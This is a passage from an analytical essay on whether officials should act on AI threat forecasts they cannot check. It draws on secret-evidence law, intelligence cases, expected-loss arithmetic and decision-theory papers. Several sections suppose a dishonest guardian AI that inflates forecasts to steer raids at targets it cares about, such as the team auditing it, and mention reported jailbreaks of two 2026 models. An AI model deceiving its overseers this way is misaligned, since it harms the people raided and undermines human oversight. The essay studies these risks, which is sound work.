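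Believing an AI's forecasts can also lead officials to let it determine their response. Suppose the AI reports a 30% chance that a pathogen will be released if nobody acts, 25% with surveillance and 2% with a raid. Officials who accept these figures and want to avoid an epidemic will find it hard to choose anything but the raid. They may never learn that a search by public-health inspectors would have reduced the risk to 3%, because the AI left out that option.

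Officials might try to protect their role by setting a rule in advance, such as searching a building when the forecast probability of a threat reaches 10% and raiding it at 30%. They would then be the ones deciding how much risk justifies each action, but the rule would turn each forecast into an instruction. Whether armed police went in would depend on the difference between 29% and 30%, which nobody could check.

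Some writers of AI scenarios proposed a distinction in 2026 between handing off trust and handing off decisions, which helps to describe this slide. People hand off trust when an AI could seriously harm them if it chose to, and they rely on it not to. They hand off decisions when the AI decides in practice, even if a human still formally approves. Both already happen on a small scale. Programmers hand off trust when they use AI-written code without being able to spot a hidden security flaw, and they hand off decisions when they accept every suggestion after a glance.

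By this definition, officials who act on the AI's uncheckable forecasts have handed off trust, because the AI could cause a raid by reporting a high enough number. They may not have handed off the decision. But one reader of the proposal asked about a president who makes all his own decisions using an AI's briefings and analyses, and thought this would look a lot like handing off the decisions too. The president may have his own views about wrongful raids and may reject some recommendations, but everything he knows about a particular case comes from the system making the recommendation.

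Another reader objected that the distinction is unclear. Shareholders rarely watch a company's employees, who could wreck the company if they all decided to, but it would be odd to say the shareholders had handed anything off. This reader would rather ask how much oversight there is, and whether one AI holds power or several competing ones do. For the pathogen case, I find those questions more useful than whether a handoff has occurred. A president briefed by two independent systems and a human agency is in a much better position than one with a single briefing, even if he approves the same raids.

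The proposal says that people should sometimes hand decisions over to an AI. It predicts that powerful people will trust the AI too early, while it may still be dangerous, and hand over decisions too late, keeping a human involved even when that mostly slows things down. In an emergency, people could die because of the delay. This argument is plausible where the AI is reliable and people have agreed on what it should aim for, but a raid does not yet meet either condition.

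### Whether people would overrule the machine

Keeping a human in charge of an AI helps only if that person sometimes rejects its advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it too readily. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for both tendencies in a security setting. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer.

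How people reacted depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Reactions also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent.

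That pattern is worrying if ministers tend to know a little about AI. But the participants were members of the public judging pictures in a survey, where no lives depended on their answers, and the study predates the forecasting systems of 2026. They could also look at the aircraft and form a view before any advice arrived. An official with the pathogen forecast would have no such picture, so she might rely on the AI more heavily, or she might distrust it because she had no other evidence.

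A government could not tell whether its officials were still checking the AI's recommendations just by counting how often they approved them. If they approved every one for a year, the AI might have been right every time, or the officials might have stopped checking. One way to tell would be to run exercises in which some recommendations contain a mistake that a careful official could find, such as a tenant missing from the file, and count how many of those the officials approve.

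## Acting on secret intelligence

Governments routinely use force on evidence that most people are not allowed to see. Voters hear about a strike after it has happened, judges receive a sworn statement that the evidence is too sensitive to show them, and allied ministers get a briefing that leaves out the sources. They are in much the same position as the officials with the pathogen forecast, except that someone can check secret intelligence. Courts and legislatures have found several ways for a few trusted people to check it for everyone else, with mixed results.

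### The state secrets privilege

In American civil cases, the government can withhold evidence if disclosing it would harm national security. The rules for this "state secrets privilege" come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In October 1948, a B-29 bomber caught fire and crashed at Waycross, Georgia, during a flight to test secret electronic equipment. Three civilian observers died, and their widows sued for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Secretary of the Air Force refused because the aircraft had been on a highly secret mission. The trial judge ordered the government to show him the report so he could decide whether it held secrets. The government declined, so he treated negligence as proven.

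The Supreme Court reversed his decision. It reasoned that having judges inspect every alleged secret would expose what the privilege protects, but having them inspect none would invite "intolerable abuses". It therefore required the head of the department that holds the information to consider the matter personally and make a formal claim. The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military secrets, and probes harder the more the other side needs the evidence. If the circumstances alone are convincing, the judge should not read the document, even in private. Once military secrets are at stake, no need is great enough to override the privilege. The Court thought the widows' need was weak because the Air Force had offered to let them question the three surviving crew members.

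In this procedure, the judge considers what harm would follow if the secret evidence came out, but not whether the evidence is accurate. Because the judge mostly accepts a senior official's answer about the harm, the privilege is itself a case of deferring to a prediction, though one without a number or a date.

In 2000 Judith Palya Loether, whose father died in the crash, learned on the internet that the Air Force had declassified its old accident reports, and she ordered the report on the crash. According to the Cato Institute, the report attributed the crash to an engine fire, and the Air Force had not fitted a heat shield that its own directives required. The families went back to court and claimed that the government had won the earlier case by fraud.

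The families' fraud claim failed in the Third Circuit's *Herring v. United States* (2005). The appeals judges thought that officials could honestly have meant to protect the workings of the B-29, although many people say the secret report held no secrets. The judges also noted that the report named the electronics squadron running the project and showed that the mission needed an aircraft able to fly at 20,000 feet or higher. Nobody can now say with confidence which of these details a Soviet spy would have wanted. But the judges applied a very demanding test for fraud, so their ruling does not show that the government needed to withhold the whole report. A judge who had read it in 1950 could perhaps have blacked out the squadron and the altitude and given the widows the page about the heat shield, which they had not seen when they settled for 75% of their original award.

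In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the state secrets privilege to whether the CIA had run a secret prison in Poland, which was already widely believed. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to give evidence for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at the secret prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already concluded that the CIA tortured him at a prison in Poland. The CIA's director declared that confirmation from insiders would still do damage, because foreign intelligence services cooperate on the understanding that the agency will never confirm their cooperation.

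The majority accepted this because press reports and even a foreign court's findings leave some doubt, which testimony from a man who helped run the interrogations could remove. Twelve of the thirteen document requests mentioned Poland, so almost any reply would have confirmed or denied the prison's location. Zubaydah's need for the location also seemed slight, because his lawyer had said that they knew where he had been held and wanted to establish how the CIA had treated him there.

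Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. He pointed out that the same contractors had already testified about other prisons under code names, and that the trial judge could have used that method again or examined the government's evidence in private. He also argued for closer scrutiny of such claims, noting that the government invoked the privilege 16 times between 1961 and 1980 and at least 49 times between 2001 and 2021, and that former officials have estimated that 50% to 90% of classified material should not be secret. The counts come from an advocacy group's brief, and some of the rise may reflect more lawsuits about secret programmes after the attacks of September 2001.

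The Congressional Research Service's *Abu Zubaydah and the State Secrets Doctrine* (2022) observes that the majority stopped short of saying that judges owe the government anything close to absolute deference. But even Gorsuch accepted that foreign affairs often involve "large elements of prophecy" that judges have no skill in assessing, a phrase he took from a 1948 opinion. A judge who received the pathogen forecast could claim the same lack of skill with more justification.

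Congress could require judges to review the disputed evidence itself when the government claims the state secrets privilege. A 2008 Senate bill would have done this, but Congress never passed it. In *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*, Louis Fisher praised the bill and told senators that Congress was the right branch to supply the missing procedures.

### What the government left out in *Korematsu*

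Officials can also show a court some of the evidence and withhold what contradicts it. In 1942 the army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, a citizen born in California, refused to go, and in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The government relied in part on a report by General John DeWitt, who had ordered the removal. DeWitt called the removal a military necessity and reported suspicious radio and light signals from the shore to enemy ships.

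Other agencies had investigated and disagreed. The FBI and the Federal Communications Commission found nothing to support the signalling claims. Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who knew the Japanese-American community, had estimated that only a small percentage of its members were potentially dangerous and that the authorities could deal with them individually. Two Justice Department lawyers, Edward Ennis and John Burling, drafted a footnote to warn the Supreme Court that the department's information conflicted with DeWitt's report. The War Department objected, and the brief went to the Court with a vaguer footnote without the warning.

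Almost forty years later, the legal historian Peter Irons found the two lawyers' memos of protest in the archives. Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga, a researcher who had herself been sent to the camps as a teenager, found a surviving copy of the first version of DeWitt's report. In it he said that nobody could have separated the loyal from the disloyal, however much time the army had. This contradicted the government's argument in court that there was too little time for individual hearings, so the War Department had rewritten the passage and burned the copies of the first version it could find. In 1983 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel overturned Korematsu's conviction because the government had knowingly withheld information from the courts. The Justice Department did not publicly admit its part until 2011, and the U.S. Supreme Court repudiated its decision only in 2018.

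The judges in 1944 could have learned from a few easily understood pages that the general's claims were in dispute. People inside the government had read those pages, understood them and objected in writing, but nobody before the Court had the job of presenting the other side.

### Closed hearings and the gist

Britain created that job in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a confidential panel of advisers was not an adequate check on deportations for national security. A special advocate is a barrister with a security clearance who represents the interests of someone whom the government accuses on secret evidence. The hearing runs roughly as follows:

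1. The minister divides the evidence into open material, which the accused person and their own lawyers see, and closed material, which they do not.
2. The special advocate meets the person and hears their side of the story.
3. The special advocate then reads the closed material, and from that point may not discuss the case with the person without the court's permission.
4. The special advocate argues that some closed material could safely be opened, in full or in summary. The judge decides, but the minister may drop a piece of evidence to avoid disclosing it.
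5. In a closed session, the special advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses and attacks its case, while the person and their own lawyers wait outside.
6. The judge gives an open judgment and, where necessary, a closed one.

The weakness of secret evidence is that the only person who might be able to explain it does not know what it is. In *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the cases of men whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. The court held that a special advocate can make up for a good deal of secrecy, but only if the accused person knows enough to give the advocate useful instructions. A man who is told that he allegedly attended a certain training camp between certain dates can offer an alibi, even if he never learns who informed on him. Two of the applicants had seen evidence about money they had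 moved or raised, but nothing that linked the money to terrorism, and the court found this unfair.

Four months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the rule to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on suspects. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009) requires the government to give suspects the gist of the case against them, meaning enough detail to answer the allegations. The government argued that this was pointless when the closed evidence was so strong that no answer could make a difference. Lord Phillips replied that judges often can't be sure of that, because a suspicion may rest on facts the suspect could innocently explain. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court was wrong and followed it only because he had to.

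The basement tenant in the pathogen case illustrates Lord Phillips's point. The gist might be that someone delivered a fermenter and growth medium to the building last month. Any resident could reply that a yeast supplier rents the basement, and would not need to know how the government learned of the deliveries or anything about the forecast based on them.

But the officials could not give the occupants this gist before the raid without warning any plotters. Control orders partly solved this problem. A judge normally had to give permission before the minister imposed one, but at that stage checked only whether the decision was "obviously flawed". In an emergency the minister could act first and go to court within days. The fuller hearing, with the gist, came afterwards. A raid could follow the same sequence, with a cleared advocate arguing the occupants' side that night and the occupants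 getting the gist once the police had secured the building. The later hearing can't undo a raid as it can lift a curfew, so the first hearing would have to examine the decision more closely than the "obviously flawed" test required.

When the government proposed in 2011 to extend closed hearings to ordinary civil cases, most special advocates told it that such hearings were inherently unfair. Parliament approved the extension in 2013. The advocates had complained, among other things, that they had no practical way to call an independent expert. An advocate who had to challenge an AI's forecast without an expert would be in a much worse position than one cross-examining an intelligence officer about an informant.

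### Cleared committees and analysts' confidence

Legislatures check secret evidence through small committees whose members may see it. Both houses of the US Congress have had intelligence committees since the 1970s. The president must report covert operations to them, but in exceptional cases can limit the report to eight senior members of Congress. The committees can question officials and cut budgets, but they can't veto a particular operation.

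Intelligence oversight committees have been better at examining old decisions than pending ones. Staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee spent years reviewing more than six million pages of CIA records on the secret prisons. In 2014, more than five years after the programme ended, the committee published a summary of almost 500 pages, which used code names to hide where the prisons were. The committee concluded that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about how well its interrogations worked. The CIA disputed parts of this, but both sides could argue from the same documents.

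All American intelligence agencies also follow a common analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which requires analysts to separate likelihood from confidence when they state their conclusions. Likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and the directive defines terms for it by percentage. For example, "unlikely" means 20 to 45% and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Confidence depends on how good the sources and reasoning are. Analysts must not put the two in one sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread.

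On this scale a 30% chance of a pathogen release is "unlikely", which may be a reason to prefer numbers. The confidence rating is harder to apply to an AI's forecast. An analyst can give one because she knows, for example, that most of the story came from a single informant with a grudge. Nobody could rate the reasoning behind the guardian AI's 30% this way without being able to follow it.

### Three decisions

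On 20 August 1998, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The main physical evidence against the factory was a soil sample that an agent had secretly collected nearby. The CIA said the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. The agency also believed that Osama bin Laden had a financial interest in the company that ran the factory.

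The factory was a major supplier of medicines to Sudan. The US government opposed Sudan's request for a United Nations inspection, and when the owner sued, an American appeals court ruled in 2010 that judges could not review the decision to strike. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, though senior officials from the time still defended it. The strike may have been a mistake, but nobody has proved it either way. Testing a second soil sample at another laboratory would have helped check the chemical claim. *The New York Times* reported in 1999 that State Department analysts had doubted the case before the strike, so the government may have had competent reviewers and made little use of them.

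Many people reviewed the intelligence for President Obama before the 2011 raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and they disagreed about whether bin Laden was living there. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser (2015) report in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* that analysts' and officials' estimates of the chance ranged from 30 or 40% to 95%. They had largely the same evidence: a courier with known links to bin Laden, high walls, burned rubbish, and a tall man who walked in the yard and never left. Obama later said that the numbers had disguised uncertainty instead of informing him, and that he had treated the chance as about 50%.

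Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that he had less reason to be confused than he thought. If someone must decide now, a spread of probabilities always reduces to a single one. An official who gives equal credence to estimates of 40%, 60% and 95% should act on their average, 65%. They think a statement of confidence is most useful when it tells the decision maker how far the estimate might move with more information. If one more day of surveillance would probably push the pathogen forecast either up to 85% or down to 5%, the officials would have a strong reason to wait a day. They would gain nothing by waiting if no information they could collect in 60 days would shift the forecast. The officials could ask the guardian AI how far its estimate might move. Unlike the forecast itself, the answer is partly checkable, because they can collect the information and see whether the estimate moves.

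Obama could also see from the spread of estimates that experienced people could examine this evidence and still have doubts, which an average would have hidden. Late in the process, the White House had analysts who had not worked on the case review it, and the lowest estimate among them was about 40%. A single AI produces one estimate, and running it a hundred times would show how much its answers vary, but not how a person or AI with different training would read the same evidence.

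The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine show how allies respond to intelligence whose sources they cannot see. From the autumn of 2021, the United States and Britain told their allies that Russia was preparing a large attack, and they declassified intelligence at an unusual rate. American officials released an estimate that Russia planned to use up to 175,000 troops, and in January 2022 the British government named a politician it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government in Kyiv. Russia invaded on 24 February.

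France and Germany, among others, had doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly because they remembered that American and British claims about Iraqi weapons had been wrong in 2003. The allies accepted most of what they could check, such as the troops visible in commercial satellite photographs, but they disagreed about what Vladimir Putin intended. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* two weeks into the war that his country's services had expected the conquest of Ukraine to carry a monstrous cost and thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost. Seeing the American sources might have changed their minds, though people who think a plan is irrational can also interpret an intercepted order as a bluff.

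The Americans also made mistakes. Many of their officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. An ally who decided in March 2022 to trust Washington's forecasts fully would have been as mistaken as one who had dismissed them in January.

### The June 2026 order against two AI models

Governments have also begun to act against AI systems on unpublished evidence. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to them, as Kahn (2026) reported. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everybody. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American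 use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

A US official confirmed the order, but most of what the public learned that week about the reasons for it came from Anthropic and the press. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. It had reviewed a demonstration that revealed a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* adds that, according to the company, the government had offered only verbal evidence.

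Press accounts differed on what first raised the alarm. Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a team at Britain's AI Security Institute said it had developed a jailbreak within a few hours of getting access to Fable 5 and extended it over two more days of testing. It also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Commerce Department was reacting to a different jailbreak, from Amazon. The department ended the controls on 30 June, according to the Digital Policy Alert. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change in a post on X.

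Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound minor, and the government may have known things it did not tell the company. Even so, people could settle the dispute. The company got something close to a gist, examined a demonstration, and replied with a specific claim that other models could find the same flaws. Any competent security team with access to the models could test that claim in an afternoon.

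### Withheld evidence and incomprehensible evidence

These arrangements for reviewing secret intelligence all assume that the right person could understand the evidence if allowed to see it. Judges may read the document, special advocates may cross-examine the officer who wrote it, and committee staff may spend years in the files. The public then trusts those people, or at least trusts that they would object publicly if something were badly wrong. The same kind of review can work for an AI forecast that rests on secret intercepts, but not for one whose reasoning no person can follow, because a security clearance gives reviewers access to the evidence without helping them understand it.

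Adversarial review can still test much of such a case. A special advocate for the people in the building could ask whether the purchase records are accurate, what the AI was never told, who chose the threshold for raising the alarm, and whether a search would do instead of a raid. She would need diligence and some hostility to pursue these questions, but she would not need to reproduce the forecast. She could not cross-examine the step from the evidence to 30%, which might be where the mistake is. She might bring in a second AI to challenge that step, but the judge could not follow the two systems' argument and would again have to compare their track records and ask how independent they are.

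Gists can also be used with AI forecasts, since most of what an occupant could usefully correct is plain fact about the building. But an AI's gist is harder to check for fairness than an intelligence officer's, which a judge can compare with the file. A person can check the facts in the AI's gist, but perhaps not whether the forecast depends on them.

Delayed disclosure is easier with AI forecasts in one respect. Herzig-Yoshinaga needed luck to find a report that the army had tried to burn, and nobody could question the General DeWitt of 1942. A government could store the AI model, everything it was given and everything it wrote, out of reach of the agency that uses it, and set a release date. Investigators could then run the same model again on the same files, or on corrected ones. Officials who expect this will be more careful about what they give the model and what they leave out. But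 the key fact in the widows' case was a missing heat shield, which an ordinary reader could understand fifty years later. The public would learn little from an incomprehensible forecast until people or their tools became capable enough to understand it.

Secret intelligence can have insiders who understand it well enough to dissent, but an AI forecast may not. The *Korematsu* evidence survived because Ennis and Burling understood it and protested on paper, and the State Department's analysts could doubt the soil sample because they knew what a soil sample could prove. If no one in the government can follow the AI's reasoning, no one there can make that kind of informed objection.

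American criminal law offers one answer to who should bear the loss when evidence stays secret. If the government prosecutes someone and refuses to disclose evidence that matters to the defence, it may have to let the defendant go. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to apply this rule to the widows because the government was the defendant in their case. A government that sends police to raid a home is much more like a prosecutor, because it started the action. AF's case ended in a similar way, when the Home Secretary gave up the control order instead of disclosing more. With an incomprehensible forecast, the government can't choose between disclosing its reasons and giving up the action, because it has no readable reasons to disclose.

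A forecast will often be both secret and unexplained, and the secrecy can hide the lack of an explanation. An official who tells a judge or a committee that she can't share the reasons for a raid may mean that sharing them would expose an informant, or that the AI gave a high number and nobody in her agency knows why. The judge or committee can't tell which she means, so a cleared reviewer should begin by asking for the name of a person who has followed the argument from the evidence to the forecast.

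## The expected-loss argument for acting

Officials may have good reason to raid the building even if nobody in the government has understood the AI's argument. They only have to think the forecast is likely enough to be right, given how many people would die if it were.

### The threshold for a raid

The argument weighs the deaths that a raid would prevent on average against the harm the raid would do. Let p be the probability that the group releases the pathogen if nobody intervenes, L the number of people the release would kill, e the share of those deaths that the raid and quarantine would avert, and C the cost of acting. Acting is worthwhile when

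p × e × L > C.

The officials express C in death-equivalents so that both sides of the comparison use the same unit. They add up the injuries, fear, lost liberty and lost income that the action would cause, and decide how many deaths would be equally bad. Suppose the release would kill 100,000 people and the raid would avert half of those deaths, since the group may keep some of the culture elsewhere. Suppose also that the raid and quarantine are as bad as 2,000 deaths, which is a high estimate for one building and a few streets. Then acting has the lower expected loss if p is above 2,000 ÷ (0.5 × 100,000), or 4%.

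At the AI's forecast of 30%, the raid would prevent 15,000 deaths on average and cause 2,000. The raid would be justified even if the forecast were much too high and the real chance were only 10%.

### Acting on partial trust

The officials may doubt the forecaster as well as the figure. Let t be the probability, given that this warning was issued, that the AI is honest and competent. If it is, they accept the 30%. If it isn't, they ignore the warning and go back to what they would have thought without it, say a 0.1% chance of a release. Their own probability is then

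p = 0.30 × t + 0.001 × (1 − t).

This passes 4% once t exceeds about 13%. The raid would be worthwhile even if the officials thought the AI was six times as likely to be broken or lying as to be reliable. An official who refuses because she can't verify the forecast is therefore committed to the strong claim that the AI has less than about a 13% chance of being reliable. If she thinks the chance is 50% and refuses anyway, she accepts an expected net loss of 5,525 lives.

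This is the best argument for deferring to a forecast that people cannot check, and it holds even if they think the AI could be wrong. But it depends on using the right value of t, which is hard to estimate. A dishonest AI might issue alarming forecasts far more often than an honest one, so t can be much lower than the officials' general trust in the system.

### What a dishonest forecaster could do with a raid

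So far the calculation has assumed that if the AI is wrong, the officials merely waste the cost of a raid. But a dishonest AI would have asked for this raid for a reason. The building might house the only team able to detect its lies, or a laboratory working on a vaccine. Let D be the extra harm done if a dishonest forecaster wanted the action. If the officials' whole doubt about the AI is that it may be dishonest, acting is worthwhile when

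[0.30 × t + 0.001 × (1 − t)] × e × L > C + (1 − t) × D.

At t = 0.5, the left-hand side is 7,525. Subtracting the 2,000 for the raid leaves 5,525. The chance of suffering D is one in two, so acting increases the expected loss once D exceeds 11,050.

| Probability that the AI is honest and competent | Largest D at which the raid still pays |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1,300 |
| 50% | 11,050 |
| 80% | 50,050 |
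| 90% | 115,050 |
| 99% | 1,285,050 |

Better forecasting raises these limits less than increasing t can. Suppose the AI, when honest, could forecast perfectly and reported 100% instead of 30%. At t = 0.5, the limit on D would rise about fourfold, to 46,050. Increasing t from 0.5 to 0.99 would raise it more than a hundredfold.

The limit on D also depends on why the officials doubt the AI. An incompetent AI picks the wrong building more or less by accident, whereas a dishonest one picks a building that matters to it. If the officials' 50% doubt consists of a 45% chance that the AI is incompetent and a 5% chance that it is dishonest, the limit becomes 110,500.

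D also depends on how much harm the action could do if someone else chose the target. Health inspectors searching one building would be unlikely to cause harm equivalent to 11,050 deaths. A missile strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war that kills millions, and if D is a million, t has to be about 99%. The same warning from the same AI can therefore justify a search but not a strike. A rule that limits what officials may do on the AI's word would cap D.

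The economists Fudenberg and Liang (2025) draw a similar conclusion about reach from a medical example in *Friend or Foe*. A planner asks an AI which patients need a risky treatment, without knowing whether it is friendly or hostile. The planner knows that 40% of patients need the treatment, and gives the AI a fact about each patient that happens to separate exactly those patients from the other 60%. A friendly AI reports this truthfully, and the planner treats the right people. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie fits everything the planner already knows, and the planner treats only people who don't need it.

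If a correct treatment is worth 1 and a needless one −1, the planner gains 0.4 per patient from the honest AI and loses 0.6 to the hostile one. Treating nobody would give 0, so consulting the AI is better than that only if the chance that it is honest is above 60%. The information that makes an honest AI useful also lets a hostile one do more harm. If the extra fact revealed nothing about who needs treatment, the planner would lose only 0.12 per patient to the same lie.

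Fudenberg and Liang find that the planner's only protection is to limit how many patients the AI can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI gets only a fact that singles out 1% of patients, it can cause needless treatment of at most that 1%. Their hostile AI knows everything and has goals exactly opposed to the planner's. A real dishonest AI would more likely have goals that conflict with its users' only occasionally, so the 60% is probably too strict for most cases.

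### Limited and universal delegation

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when a person should let an AI choose for her. In their model, the answer depends on how accurate the AI's beliefs are, how closely its values match hers, and its reach, meaning the actions open to it and the problems these lead to.

Universal delegation means that a person would hand any decision to an AI and never expect to do worse than by choosing herself. If the AI shares her values, this requires "total trust", which means that whenever she learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain size, she must expect so too. If their values may differ, the requirement is stricter. After learning what the AI believes and wants, she must agree with it about every pair of actions on which she has a preference. Roughly, this is because if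 they disagreed about even one pair, she might face a choice between just those two actions and would rather make it herself.

Limited delegation is much easier to justify. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain a loss of $400 or a gain of $25, $100 or $225. On average the box loses her $12.50, so she leaves it shut. Bob can look in another box and learn one amount that hers doesn't contain. But he gives large sums less than proportional weight, so he sometimes opens the box when she wouldn't want him to. If he decides for her, and leaves the box shut when he is indifferent, she makes about $23 on average. She would make about $29 if he shared her values exactly, and nothing if she decided alone. The paper still recommends delegating when Alice pays Bob $50, though that is more than his help is worth to her.

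Delegating to someone with better information doesn't always give a better result. In another example the box holds −5, 3 or 8, and Bob has the same kind of clue but overvalues or undervalues every outcome at random. Over the twelve possible cases, Alice averages 1.92 by delegating and 2 by always opening the box. The paper's printed score for delegating is too low because it leaves out two of Bob's gains.

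These results support letting an imperfectly aligned guardian AI make limited decisions, such as which of a city's laboratories inspectors visit next, but not giving it the final say on every threat and every response. The raid is a limited decision only if the AI has a limited choice of targets. An AI that could pick one building a month from a whole country could choose a newspaper, a rival's data centre or the office that audits it.

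The model also assumes that Alice can assign probabilities to what the AI believes and wants, and those probabilities are most of what the officials lack. People often learn whom to trust by trial and error, but a longer version of the paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), concedes that trial and error works less well as the stakes rise.

### The one percent doctrine

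According to the journalist Ron Suskind, US Vice-President Dick Cheney made a cruder version of the expected-loss argument in November 2001. Intelligence officials had told Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden a few weeks before the attacks of 11 September. In a passage Suskind reads aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney answers that the government must treat even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb "as a certainty, in terms of our response".

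Acting on a 1% chance can be sensible. If a bomb would kill a million people and a raid would avert half of those deaths, then at a 1% chance that the threat is real, the raid averts an expected 5,000 deaths, more than the 2,000 it would cause. The mistake is to respond as if the chance were 100%. The expected benefit would then be 500,000 deaths averted, which would seem to justify actions that cause up to a hundred times as many deaths as the 1% chance warrants.

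The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in the London Review of Books in 2008, describes where this can lead. Many officials who sincerely thought that Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction would have put the chance at one in three or one in five. That was far above Cheney's threshold, so the doctrine did not let them weigh the harm an invasion would do. The war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis. In 2003 soldiers also filled Grand Central Station in New York several times because analysts believed they had found coded targets in al-Qaeda's messages, a belief that Waldron says was baseless.

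In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors*, Suskind says that the one percent doctrine made mere suspicion the standard for using American power. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), a review of his book, points out that the administration didn't treat every 1% threat as a certainty. This makes the doctrine less alarming as a description of policy. But it also means that officials were choosing which threats to apply it to, without any guidance from the doctrine on how to choose.

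A guardian AI would make the doctrine much more harmful because it could find many unlikely threats. If it put the threat from each of 500 groups at 1%, the doctrine would require 500 raids. Using the original figures for the pathogen, the raids would together avert an expected 250,000 deaths but do harm equivalent to a million deaths.

### Pascal's mugging

The formula goes wrong when L is large enough. If the AI said that the pathogen would kill more than 4 million people, the threshold would fall below 0.1%, the probability the officials assign when they don't believe the AI at all. Under the formula, they should then raid the building even if they are sure that the warning is a lie.

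*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) tells a story with the same structure. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and the offer at 100 on average, so he hands the wallet over. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had invented the problem earlier. His version is closer to a threat forecast because the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, as EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* explains.

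Early in Bostrom's story, Pascal makes a good reply that he later drops, which is that the mugger might repay 100 livres but is much less likely to repay 20,000. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, builds on this reply and argues that a promise should become less credible as the promised sum grows. The officials can apply the same reasoning to death tolls. Suppose their background probability is inversely proportional to the death toll, falling from 0.1% for 100,000 deaths to 0.0025% for 4 million. Acting on a warning they wholly disbelieve would then avert 50 expected deaths however large L becomes, which is never enough to justify the raid.

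The economist Robin Hanson proposed a related "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a claim that one person's choice will affect an enormous number of people. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could rule out such claims even when they are probable enough to act on. This objection matters for pandemics, because influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and a government that discounted every warning of millions of deaths could ignore a warning of the next such pandemic. The officials need a penalty based on how often outbreaks of each size occur, but engineered pathogens have almost no history from which to estimate this.

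In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. The officials could use this advice too. If they calculate that they should obey a known liar, they have probably made a mistake. The problem remains without the magic, though. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* asks a stranger in a pub to buy him a pint, and relies only on realistic, minute chances that everyday actions will affect humanity's long-term future.

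The original pathogen forecast is still not a Pascal's mugging. A 30% chance is far higher than one in 10 quadrillion, and people buy insurance against disasters with much less than a 4% chance of happening. The forecast would start to resemble a mugging if officials barely trusted the AI and the expected loss was large mainly because the reported death toll was so high.

### Precaution on both sides

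Many officials would invoke the precautionary principle, which in its strong form calls for action against a possible harm even when nobody can show that the harm is likely. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this gives no guidance, because acting and not acting both create risks, and the principle forbids both. The pathogen case illustrates his objection well, since officials would have to carry out the raid to guard against the plot and refuse it to guard against a deceptive AI.

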